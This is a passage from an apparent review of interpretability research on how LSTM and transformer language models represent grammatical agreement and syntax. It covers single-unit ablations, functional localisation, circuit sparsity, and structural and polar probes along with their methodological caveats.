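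The plural and singular units also need a signal that controls when they hold their value. To find it, the researchers used all the units to predict how many phrases were open at each word. They chose sentences in which this count was unrelated to word position, which Cai and colleagues could not do with the free conversations they recorded. The prediction explained 85% of the variation in the count. Unit 1150, one of the units that contributed most, becomes more active between the subject and its verb and drops right after the verb, even when two other nouns and verbs come in between. It has unusually strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and unusually strong negative connections to their input gates. Its activity therefore helps the number units keep their stored value and reduces the effect of new nouns.

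This is stronger evidence for grammar units than anything from human recordings, because the units' activity, their connections and the effect of removing them all fit the same explanation.

### Two numbers, one store

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) repeated the search in Italian with 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked the units by the damage each did when removed alone, then removed them cumulatively, starting with the most damaging. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, average accuracy fell to chance after two removals (about 0.15% of the units) and to about 10% after further removals. The networks were then predicting a singular verb nearly every time, so singular seems to be the default, with the removed units mostly signalling plural.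 For grammatical gender, accuracy came close to chance after three removals.

Some networks had separate units for singular and plural, while others had one unit that was positive for plural and negative for singular. Training can therefore produce a local code reliably, even though the arrangement of that code varies between networks.

A network with such a small store should struggle to track the grammatical number of two subjects at once. In *The keys that the man near the cabinets holds rattle*, the network must still have two numbers stored when it reaches "cabinets": the singular of "man", for "holds", and the plural of "keys", for "rattle". But the long-range units are already storing the number of "keys", and the short-range units have switched to that of "cabinets". As predicted, when the two subjects differed in number, the network got the inner verb wrong more often than right,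 usually giving it the number of the outer subject. It did better than chance on the outer verb, and also on the inner verb when that verb directly followed its subject.

The team then asked 61 Italian speakers to spot errors in such sentences. They too missed more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, even though the outer verb is further from its subject. But they stayed slightly above chance (p = 0.028), and lengthening the inner gap, which made the network worse, did not make them significantly worse. The similarity suggests that people can also track only a few grammatical numbers at a time, but not that they use a few dedicated neurons to do it, because a distributed code with little capacity would produce similar errors.

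Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the gates made the code local. The two-neuron example from the first section shows how this could work. Suppose a network has to keep the subject's number and replace the tense. In code 1, it can clear the tense neuron and leave the number neuron alone. In code 2, each neuron blends number and tense, so the network would have to work out the old tense and subtract it from both neurons. Gates that act on each unit separately therefore favour giving each property its own unit. If this explanation is right, the local code results as much from the design of LSTMs as from the nature of grammar.

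### Looking for grammar units in transformers

A transformer has less need for a unit that stores grammatical number. At "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet", an attention head can retrieve information directly from "keys", so no unit has to hold the number across the words in between.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for grammar units in seven transformers with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used functional localisation, a method from brain imaging. Researchers find the brain's language network by comparing its responses to sentences and to lists of non-words, as *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) describes. Kryvosheieva and colleagues instead compared responses to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

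The sentences came from BLiMP, a benchmark that covers 67 grammatical phenomena in English with 1,000 minimal pairs for each. A pair for subject-verb agreement might be *The keys rattle* and *The keys rattles*. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, cautions that BLiMP covers only part of English syntax and favours phenomena that fit neatly into minimal pairs.

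For each unit, the team took the activation at the last token of every sentence, dropped the sign, and compared the grammatical with the ungrammatical sentences using Welch's t:

t = (mean_g − mean_u) / √(s_g²/n + s_u²/n),

where s² is the variance and n is the number of sentences of each kind. For each phenomenon they kept the 1% of units with the highest t, which is between 675 and 1,310 units depending on the model. These were units of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

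This method finds units that respond differently when a rule is broken, and these need not be the units that store number. A unit like the LSTM's plural unit would be active for both *The keys rattle* and *The keys rattles*, and inactive for both versions of a sentence about one key. As long as singular and plural subjects are balanced, its t-value would be close to zero. Dropping the sign would also hide a unit that is positive for plural and negative for singular. We therefore can't tell from these results whether transformers have number units like those in the LSTM.

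The selection was consistent. When the team split the sentences for a phenomenon in half and selected units using each half, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, averaged over the models. Two random sets would share about 1%. Grammatical sentences with shuffled labels also gave an overlap of about 1%, so the units were not selected just for having unusually large or variable activity. However, BLiMP's sentences come from templates, and both halves contain the same superficial differences between right and wrong sentences. Units selected with BLiMP also overlapped more than chance with units selected using other collections of sentences, which is better evidence that the units respond to grammar.

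To test whether the models depend on these units, the team selected them using half of the sentences, set them to zero and tested the models on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop was 20.91 points in Gemma, 12.72 in Mistral, 0.76 in DeepSeek and between 3.9 and 5.5 in the other four models. Accuracy did not fall more for phenomena with more consistent units.

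### What agreement shares

The 67 phenomena mostly did not share one common set of units. No unit was in the top 1% for all of them, and the most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52. The clearest grouping involved three kinds of agreement. Phenomena shared an average of 40% of their units within subject-verb agreement, 69% within determiner-noun agreement ("this key", "these keys"), and 23% within agreement between a pronoun such as "herself" and the noun it refers to. The overlap across these three groups was 15–23%, compared with 6–8% between agreement and the other phenomena.

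Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category inside language models. To check whether the shared units respond to meaning instead, they replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, leaving the grammar intact, and selected the units that responded to the change. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13%.

The 13% overlap is somewhat lower than the overlap between different kinds of agreement, but about twice the overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to unexpected words in general. There is good evidence that agreement phenomena share units, but weaker evidence that those units specialise in grammar.

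The team studied other languages only in Gemma. Units selected for Russian and Chinese phenomena were also consistent, with the overlap between halves averaging 66% for Russian and 82% for Chinese. Several kinds of agreement, though not all, again formed coherent groups. The overlap with English agreement units was 10% for Russian and only 2% for Chinese. But "agreement" means something rather different in Chinese. The benchmark includes the choice of classifier, a word that goes between a number and a noun and depends on the noun's meaning, such as the shape of the object.

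A larger comparison used only subject-verb number agreement. Across 90 languages, the overlap in units ranged from 72% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero between Tamil and Breton. In 1,586 pairs drawn from the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, languages with more similar syntax shared more units. We would expect this if the model reused grammatical mechanisms across languages. But Serbo-Croatian and Czech also have similar words and endings, which could lead a model to reuse units without any abstract representation of number. Comparing languages with similar syntax but unrelated vocabularies would help separate these explanations.

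### Is the top 1% a code or a cut-off?

Consistently selecting the same top 1% of units shows that the measurements are reliable, but it doesn't show that the code is local. Any ranking has a top 1%, even when the property is spread over every unit. Suppose the units' sensitivities to a violation follow a bell curve centred on zero. With enough sentences, an experimenter would select nearly the same top 1% each time, yet those units would account for only about 7% of the total squared sensitivity.

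Removing units is more informative, especially when the number removed varies. If a code is local, removing the first few units should cause most of the damage. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the experiment with different cut-offs, and once with the removed units set to the model's average activation instead of zero.

| Units removed | Accuracy lost, selected units (points) | Accuracy lost, random units (points) | Difference |
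|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1%, set to the average | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

Removing the first 0.5% of units in the ranking does more damage than removing the next 0.5%, so the ranking partly reflects how much units matter. But the effect is much smaller than in the Italian LSTMs, where removing about 0.15% of the units reduced good performance to guessing. Removing 5% of units at random does so much damage that choosing them by rank makes little difference.

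The result for average activations also calls for caution, because the average is almost zero in five of the seven models. In those five, setting units to the average instead of zero changes little, so the extra damage from random units presumably comes mostly from the other two, GPT-2 and Gemma. At least in those two models, the measured importance of the selected units depends heavily on which value the experimenter substitutes for their activations.

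A statistical threshold would avoid fixing the number of units in advance. *TopoLM* (2024), which describes a language model with a brain-like spatial layout, selects every unit whose response to sentences and non-words differs significantly after correction for multiple tests. The search can then come back empty. But significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. With 1,000 sentences of each kind, a difference of only a tenth of a standard deviation gives

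t = 0.1 × √(1000/2) ≈ 2.2,

which would be significant in a single test. Given enough sentences, most units might pass.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that selecting a top percentage of units may overlook distributed codes. Their results fit a graded code, in which some units matter more than others, at least as well as they fit a local one.

### Where a coordinate can have a meaning of its own

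Another reason for caution is that the residual stream gives its coordinates no special role. Besides its attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token separately. If r is the residual stream, a is the output of the attention heads and m is the output of the MLP, then each layer computes

new r = r + a + m.

Attention heads and MLPs read from the stream through weighted sums and write to it by adding more weighted sums. Suppose an engineer rotated the whole stream, as code 2 in the two-neuron example rotates and reflects code 1, and adjusted the weights for reading and writing to match. The model would make exactly the same predictions, but a property that had been on one coordinate could now be spread over thousands. (Real models are not perfectly indifferent to the choice of coordinates. Some have a few with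 unusually large values, for example.)

Inside an MLP, however, rotating the activity changes what the MLP computes. The MLP turns its input into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and combines the results into its output. Suppose the function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if (1, −1) is first converted to the coordinates of code 2, it becomes (0, 1.41), which the function leaves unchanged, and converting back gives (1, −1) again. No simple adjustment of the weights before and after the function can make up for this difference.

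Interpretability researchers call such coordinates a privileged basis. LSTM gates similarly privilege individual units, because they too act on one number at a time. This makes training more likely to align properties with single units, but doesn't guarantee it. The final output of the MLP has no privileged basis, because it is a weighted sum of the inner units that goes straight into the residual stream.

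### About 200 units for agreement

Many interpretability researchers believe that single units are the wrong level at which to explain a language model, because its properties are spread over many units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to single units because they used the outputs of MLPs rather than the activations inside them.

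They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences in four structures, including phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". Each sentence had a partner in which the subject had the opposite number. The team measured the model's preference for the correct verb as

m = score of the correct form − score of the wrong form,

where the scores are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities.

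Testing every unit by removing it would take far too long, so the team estimated each unit's contribution as

contribution = (v − v′) × ∂m/∂v.

Here v is the unit's activation for the original sentence, v′ is its activation for the partner, and ∂m/∂v is the rate at which the preference changes with the unit's activation. If a unit has a value of 3 after "secretaries" and 1 after "secretary", and the preference rises by 0.2 for each increase of 1 in activation, the unit's contribution is 0.4. The best version of the method, RelP, computes ∂m/∂v in a simplified copy of the model, with the attention weights and other nonlinear parts frozen at their values for that sentence. It needs one backward pass through the model instead of the older method's ten.

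These estimates only ranked the units. To test the ranking, the researchers went back to the original model, kept the highest-ranked units working, and fixed the others at their average activations. They scored the result as

faithfulness = (m with only the chosen units − m with none) / (m of the full model − m with none).

A faithfulness of 1 means the chosen units preserve the whole preference. They also did the reverse, fixing the chosen units and leaving the others working. The resulting score, completeness, should be 0. For example, if the preference is 4 in the full model and 0 with every unit fixed, a set that preserves 3.8 has a faithfulness of 0.95. If 0.2 remains when only that set is fixed, its completeness is 0.05.

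About 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP units, fewer than one in 2,000, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Arora and colleagues count a unit separately at each word position, so the number of different units may be even lower. With the older ranking method, circuits of inner MLP units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. Two Gemma models gave similar results. With RelP, the circuits were about as small as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed largely because they thought single units were unsuitable.

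So a unit-level account of agreement apparently doesn't have to be enormous. But 200 units is still far more than the LSTM's two number units, and the units in a small circuit may not each represent one thing. In the "secretaries" sentences, the important units at the subject and the following preposition generally reflect the subject's number, and those at the last noun before the verb reflect the form of the coming verb. One of the noun units is active for plurals in several languages, including English "EVs" and a Russian plural adjective. These two words share neither an ending nor a meaning, so the unit seems to represent number abstractly.

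Other units are harder to label. One of the largest contributors at the last noun is strongly positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino", and strongly negative on plural nouns and verbs in other languages. It is clearly related to number, but its sign also depends on the language or the type of phrase. These descriptions are based mostly on the words that activate each unit most strongly, so they can miss weaker responses to other properties. The 200 units could therefore form a compact distributed code, a local code with many copies, or a mixture of the two.

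### Selective, necessary and sufficient

A unit is selective if it responds to one property and little else. It is necessary for a behaviour if the model fails to show that behaviour without it. A set of units is sufficient if the model still shows the behaviour when only those units respond normally to the sentence.

| | Selective? | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two number units of Lakretz and colleagues | Apparently, for the subject's number | Yes, each for its own number across a distracting noun | Not tested |
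| The top 1% of Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Only partly | As a group, and only weakly in most models | Not tested |
| The 200 units of Arora and colleagues | Some, perhaps | As a group | Yes, with attention working |

A selective unit may be unnecessary because other units do the same thing. If ten number units each add 0.5 to the preference for a plural verb, removing one lowers the total from 5 to 4.5, and the model still chooses the plural. Removing units one at a time would therefore fail to identify any of the ten. The LSTM's short-range code behaves somewhat like this. Removing single units did little harm in short sentences, but removing ten short-range units together did significantly more harm than removing ten random units.

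A unit can also be necessary without being selective. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) reports that removing the parts of a model's activity that respond most to ungrammatical sentences makes those sentences more probable, as expected. But the removal often affected grammatical sentences about as much, so the removed parts seem to influence the probability of sentences in general.

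Results also depend on the choice of test. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling the 1.1% of MLP units most associated with word classes changed the class of the predicted next word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% for random units. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found that removing syntactic units reduced accuracy by only about 3%. A change of word class is not necessarily an error, so the larger figure may not mean more damage to the model's grammar. For example, "The keys to the cabinet" can be followed by either "rattle" or "and", which belong to different word classes.

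Arora and colleagues fixed only MLP units in this test, so those units may have been sufficient only because the attention heads could still carry information from "secretaries" to the end of the phrase. The heads may be responsible for much of the model's agreement. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying three attention heads in Pythia 1B, a small transformer, improved subject-verb agreement, but only in sentences where a phrase or clause with a distracting noun came between the subject and the verb. The LSTM needed its plural and singular units for the same kind of sentence. In a transformer, attention heads, which a search for single units would never examine, may do part of what those units did.

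## What does a probe show when it recovers a sentence's structure?

Examining units one at a time can miss grammatical information that a model spreads over many of them. A probing classifier, or probe, is used to look for directions in the combined activity of a layer's units that correspond to a property. Researchers have used probes to recover word classes, grammatical number and most of the dependency links in ordinary sentences. But a probe is trained on labeled examples, so it's unclear how much of the recovered structure was in the model's activity and how much the probe learned from the labels.

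### From labelled sentences to a score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model still carries the number of "keys" when it reaches "cabinet". The researcher runs the model on several thousand phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet" and "the key to the cabinets", saves one layer's activity h at the last word, and labels each phrase by the number of its subject. The language model stays as it was, and only the probe learns. A linear probe has one weight per unit and a constant b, and it computes

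p(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b))).

If w · h + b is 0, the probability is 50%, and if it is 2, 88%. Training adjusts the weights until the correct labels get high probabilities. The probe's score is the share of new phrases it then labels correctly. These phrases should contain new nouns, because otherwise the probe could simply learn that "keys" goes with "plural".

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a companion article to the best-known paper in this area, points out that even a perfect score shows only that this kind of probe can extract the property.

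### Turning a tree into distances

Grammatical number has two values, so it suits a classifier. A whole dependency structure is harder to recover because it is a tree, while the model's activity is a set of lists of numbers. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, addressed this by describing the tree through the distances between words. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them.

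In Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme, *The keys to the cabinet rattle* has five links: The–keys, keys–rattle, keys–cabinet, to–cabinet and the–cabinet.

| Pair | Positions apart | Links apart |
|---|---|---|
| keys, rattle | 4 | 1 |
| cabinet, rattle | 1 | 2 |
| keys, cabinet | 3 | 1 |
| to, rattle | 3 | 3 |

Hewitt and Manning used the older Stanford Dependencies, in which "to" comes between "keys" and "cabinet" in the tree, so "cabinet" and "rattle" are three links apart. The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, because words at distance 1 are directly linked.

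Points in space also have distances, so we can test whether a model places its words at distances that match the tree. Ordinary distances can't match it exactly. "Keys" has three neighbours, "The", "cabinet" and "rattle", each one link from "keys" and two links from the others. "Keys" would have to lie halfway between each pair, which is impossible for three separate points. Squared distances can match the tree. If "rattle" is at (0, 0), "keys" is one step along the first axis at (1, 0), and "cabinet" is one step further along the second axis at (1, 1), then by Pythagoras the squared distance from "cabinet" to "rattle" is 1² + 1² = 2, the number of links between them. If every link gets its own axis, this holds for every pair of words. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances also fitted better in practice.

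A model's activity also has to carry word meaning and much else, so the raw distances won't match the tree. The structural probe therefore learns a matrix B that keeps some directions and discards others. Suppose each word has three numbers, the third has to do with meaning, and B keeps only the first two:

| Word | h | Bh |
|---|---|---|
| keys | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| cabinet | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1) |
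| rattle | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0) |

Before the transformation, the squared distance is 10 between "keys" and "rattle" and 6 between "cabinet" and "rattle", so the wrong noun is closer to the verb. Afterwards the values are 1 and 2, as in the tree. In general the probe's distance between words i and j is

d_B(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²,

and training chooses B to minimise

Σ_sentences (1/n²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j) |,

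where d_T is the number of links in the annotated tree and n is the number of words in the sentence. The same B has to work for every sentence.

To recover a tree from the probe's distances for a new sentence, software links the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. The usual score is the share of annotated links that appear in the recovered tree. This score can be high even when an important link is wrong. If the probe places "rattle" 0.9 from "cabinet" and 1.1 from "keys", with everything else correct, the software links the verb to "cabinet". Four of the five links are still right, so the score is 80%, but the missing link is the one that agreement depends on.

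### What the structural probe found in 2019

Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo, a model based on LSTMs, and BERT, an early transformer that uses the words on both sides of each position. They trained the probes on annotated newspaper text. A second probe used the squared length of Bh to estimate how many links separate a word from the root, the word at the top of the tree (here "rattle").

| | Links recovered | Root found |
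|---|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's embeddings without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same, passed through an untrained network | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The untrained network is the most useful comparison. It mixes information from neighbouring words at random, and its probe was trained on the same labelled trees. BERT's lead of almost 23 points over it must therefore come from BERT's own training, which included no trees.

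The structure was also compact. Each word's activity had 768 or 1,024 numbers, but a matrix B with 64 or 128 rows recovered as many links as a larger one. Later work suggests that several languages share part of this code. According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), a single linear probe of a multilingual BERT could reconstruct dependency distances in all the languages tested. The same review reports that, in most languages, BERT and ELMo matched Universal Dependencies better than a scheme closer to surface word order, so a score depends partly on which grammar the annotators used.

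### Adding the type and direction of a link

The structural probe can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because in both sentences each noun is one link from the verb. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) uses the angle between words as well as the distance. Its polar probe learns one matrix, B, which is trained to make distances match the tree, as before, and to make the arrows B(hᵢ − hⱼ) between linked words point the same way when the links have the same type and at right angles when they don't.

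To label a new link, the probe computes the cosine of the angle between the link's arrow and the average arrow for each type. A cosine near 1 or −1 identifies the type, and its sign shows which of the two words is the head, the word on which the other depends.

The two goals conflict in some sentences. In "the big old key", the same type of link joins each adjective to "key". If both arrows were identical, "big" and "old" would be at the same point, at distance 0, even though they are two links apart. So no matrix can satisfy both goals perfectly.

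With the polar probe, two links of the same type were better aligned than two links of different types 95% of the time. The figure was 74% for the structural probe, 80% for the raw activity with no probe, and 50%, or chance, for a polar probe on an untrained model. Diego-Simón and colleagues think the raw activity scores this high because words of one class lie close together, so an arrow between a determiner and a noun already differs from one between a noun and a verb. Word class alone can't separate subjects from objects, though, since both link a noun to a verb.

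On the full task of finding each link with its type and direction, the scores were 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama 2 7B and 60.6% for Mistral 7B. The structural probe's score for Llama 2 was only about half as high.

The team also looked at nested sentences, such as "The book that the boy reads fascinates my teacher". The words of the main clause had almost the same positions with or without the clause about the boy. In a model that reads from left to right, part of this match is guaranteed. "The book" has exactly the same activity in both sentences, because the model hasn't yet reached the words that differ. Only the match from "fascinates" onward can be evidence of an abstract code.

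### Long links, deep links and varied words

Average scores on ordinary text make probes look more accurate than they are, because most links between words in such text are short. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025), the same group tested both kinds of probe on 80,000 constructed sentences. Putting three words between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy by about 40 points. Deeper embedding also reduced accuracy, while the predictability of the words made little difference.

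In *The keys to the cabinet are big*, the polar probe tends to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet". Errors were more common when the two nouns had the same number. People's agreement errors show the reverse pattern, but the probe's pattern makes sense when the task is to find the subject, because the verb's ending can help only if the nouns differ in number. The ending rules out "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets rattles" but not in "The keys to the cabinets rattle". The recovered links therefore seem to depend partly on matching word forms.

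This somewhat weakens the case for treating a high probe score as proof that the model represents whole trees. Llama and Mistral choose the correct verb form in many such sentences. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probe may have learned mostly from links between adjacent words, that the model may store syntax in a form no linear probe can read properly, or that the model's own representation may be faulty. BERT made the error less often, perhaps because it can revise its representation of "keys" after seeing the verb.

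Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, measured how well structural probes recovered each of 42 types of grammatical link between words. The probes recovered links in fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries best, and links between clauses worst. They recovered verbs' links to their objects better than those to their subjects. The average distance between the linked words, the spread of those distances, and the variety of head words together explained about 74% of the variation between types.

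They measured variety with a version of entropy that counts similar words as partly the same:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y).

p(x) is how often word x is the head of this type of link, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of x and y, from 0 to 1. The result is 1 bit for two equally common, unrelated heads and 0 for two interchangeable ones. Recovery fell by about 8 points with each additional bit, and the pattern held in five models, from BERT to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. A perfectly abstract representation of "subject of" would work equally well for any verb, so Vigneaux and colleagues take the drop as a limit on abstraction in language models. The drop could also come from a limit of the probe, which has to fit every verb with one matrix. The researchers add that nobody has yet proved that the models use the structure these probes detect.

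Other recent work applies the method to finer points of theory. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trained a structural probe on ordinary dependencies and then measured its distances in sentences with moved question words. The differences between conditions were modest, about 5–20% of the baseline distance, and a distance learned from dependency links isn't ideal for testing a different theory of grammar.

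### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A flexible enough probe could learn almost any labels, including arbitrary ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed to measure this by giving the probe labels that have nothing to do with grammar. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the two steps for word classes. The researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random class, then relabels the whole corpus accordingly. "Cabinet" might become a preposition, and it stays one wherever it appears. The only way to do well is to memorise the assignments. The selectivity of a probe is then

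selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Here, selectivity describes the probe rather than a neuron or unit. A probe that scores 95% on real word classes and 93% on random ones has a selectivity of 2 points, the difference between the two scores, so its high score is weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy on word classes. Multilayer probes were better at finding dependency links, and Hewitt and Liang could make them more selective with a fairly small loss of accuracy.

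A control task is a good test for memorisation, but high selectivity can still mislead. For example, a probe trained on embeddings without context, in which nouns lie near other nouns, could learn one boundary around the nouns. That boundary would help a great deal with real word classes but not with random ones, so the probe would be selective even though the embeddings held no information about the sentence.

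Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks don't resemble language. Their example is "love", which can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task. The best possible solution to the control task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for any new word.

A probe's success is also hard to attribute to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which extracts labels with a learned prompt instead of a separate classifier, got 74.48% on random labels, 19.80 points below its accuracy on real word classes. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would have been the worst of the methods compared, although other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that the representation can't contain random labels. An embedding usually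 identifies its word, and the word determines the random label, so in a sense the embedding does contain the label.

### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the model's activity. In one version of the method, the sender and receiver train identical probes. The sender transmits the first block of labels without using a probe, and both sides train on that block. The sender then uses the probe to compress the next block, both sides retrain on all the labels sent so far, and the process repeats. A label to which the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send.

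Suppose there are 1,000 singular-or-plural labels, and encoding the first 100 takes 1 bit each. If grammatical number is easy to read from the activity, the next 100 might need 0.5 bits each and the remaining 800 might average 0.1, for a total of 100 + 50 + 80 = 230 bits. If the probe has to memorise words one by one, those last two blocks might need 0.9 and 0.3 bits per label, for a total of 100 + 90 + 240 = 430 bits. Both probes could eventually reach the same accuracy, but the second needs more examples to get there, which increases its description length. Voita and Titov tested a multilayer probe already known for poor selectivity, and argue that description length, unlike selectivity, doesn't require careful tuning of the probe.

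Pimentel and colleagues take a more radical position. If the aim is to find out how much information the activity h contains about a property T, researchers should use the best probe they can build. The mutual information satisfies

I(T, h) ≥ H(T) − L,

where L is the probe's average surprise, in bits, at the correct labels for the whole population of examples. No probe can have a lower average surprise than the uncertainty that really remains once h is known. If number has an entropy of 1 bit, a simple probe with L = 0.4 shows that at least 0.6 bits are present, and a better one with L = 0.1 shows at least 0.9. On this view, rejecting the second probe because it is too powerful means preferring a worse estimate.

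It is correct that the information about structure is present in h, but this is a weak claim. The words alone already contain whatever information h does, and a powerful enough probe could read it from them. Similarly, the auditory nerve already carries whatever a sentence's sound reveals about its grammar.

Training can contribute a more convenient format, which simple probes and description lengths measure. The work of Hewitt and Liang and of Voita and Titov therefore bears more directly on whether a network encodes grammar in a usable way. However, their results depend on the chosen probe and amount of data, and a failure may only mean that the format is nonlinear. Pimentel and colleagues also suggest comparing the activity with a simpler function of it, such as the word's identity. Both sides have good reason to want that comparison, since it shows what context adds.

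### Word identity, position and meaning

The simplest way to control for word identity is to test the probe on words whose label depends on the sentence. A word-class probe should label "rattle" correctly both as a noun and as a verb, and a probe for subjects should classify the same noun correctly before and after the verb. *Conditional probing* offers a more general method, which compares a probe given only the context-free embeddings with one given both those embeddings and the layer of interest. The difference in their performance measures how much information the layer adds in a form the probe can use.

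Word position needs a separate control, for the same reasons as in the recordings of free conversation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in probes of reasoning steps, and its two controls would transfer easily. One gives every item at the same position the same random label, so the probe can predict the label only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among items at the same position. For embedding depth, the second control would shuffle the depths of fifth words only among other fifth words, and a probe that relied only on word position would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

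Meaning is harder to remove. Keys rattle more often than cabinets do, so a probe could link "keys" to "rattle" without any syntax. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested two kinds of probe on Jabberwocky sentences, like "The blicks to the tammet prindle". A reader can still tell that the blicks are doing the prindling. Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes had relied partly on statistical patterns in word meaning. With one of the probes, GPT-2 scored below a simple baseline. In some cases a large lead over the baseline remained, such as 20.4 points for BERT.

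The remaining lead is evidence of structure that doesn't depend on familiar words. The loss is harder to interpret. A model splits an invented word into unfamiliar pieces, so its analysis of the sentence may get worse, and the probe's loss would then reflect a real failure in the model. Maudslay and Cotterell urge caution about drawing conclusions on what the models have learned. Senseless combinations of real words would be a cleaner test, because the model has good embeddings for those words. Diego-Simón and colleagues came close to this test by constructing sentences from words drawn at random from a shared list. Their probes still beat the raw activity in most conditions but had great difficulty with distance.

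### When the probe does better than the model

Most of these objections concern probes that find too much, but a probe can also find something real that the model doesn't seem to use. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) studied verbs whose subject isn't stated. The understood subject of "leave" is Mary in "John told Mary to leave" but John in "John promised Mary to leave". A model that always picks the nearest noun gets the first sentence right and the second wrong.

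The team compared three measures on the same 48 items in English, Chinese and German: the model's answers, the word scores produced by applying the model's own final conversion step to earlier layers, and the output of trained linear probes. The largest gap was in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. On sentences like the one with "promised", its answers were right 25.0% of the time, while the conversion step applied to earlier layers reached 66.7% and the best probe reached 90.3%. A gap remained in a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, which chose the right paraphrase for 58.3% of such sentences, while a probe was right every time.

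These figures need some discounting because Lu and colleagues report the best result across all layers and five choices of input, which means 140 probes for a model with 28 layers. If all 140 performed at chance independently on 48 items, the best would typically score about 69%. The scores of 60–67% for the two Gemma 4 models and one Llama 3.2 model are therefore no evidence that the information is there. The Qwen models' scores of 83–100% are well above that level. However, a probe could still succeed by recognising the verb "promised" rather than the sentence's structure, so their additional check, which holds out whole verbs, matters more here than testing more layers or models would.

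*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) trained three syntactic probes on 32 models and found that the probe scores did not predict accuracy on BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, either overall or for individual phenomena. This doesn't show that the models don't use the structure, because the tests measure different things. Rejecting *The keys rattles* doesn't require recovering every link in a newspaper sentence. But a probe score can't replace a test of a model's grammar. Erasing the recovered structure and observing the model's behaviour is a more direct test of whether the model uses it.

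### Ranking units by a probe's weights

A linear probe has one weight for each unit, so an easy way to look for grammar units is to train the probe and rank the units by the size of their weights. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple supervised method of this kind. The weights did show whether the code was local in the first section's two-neuron example, but in a real network with many redundant units they can reflect the experimenter's settings instead.

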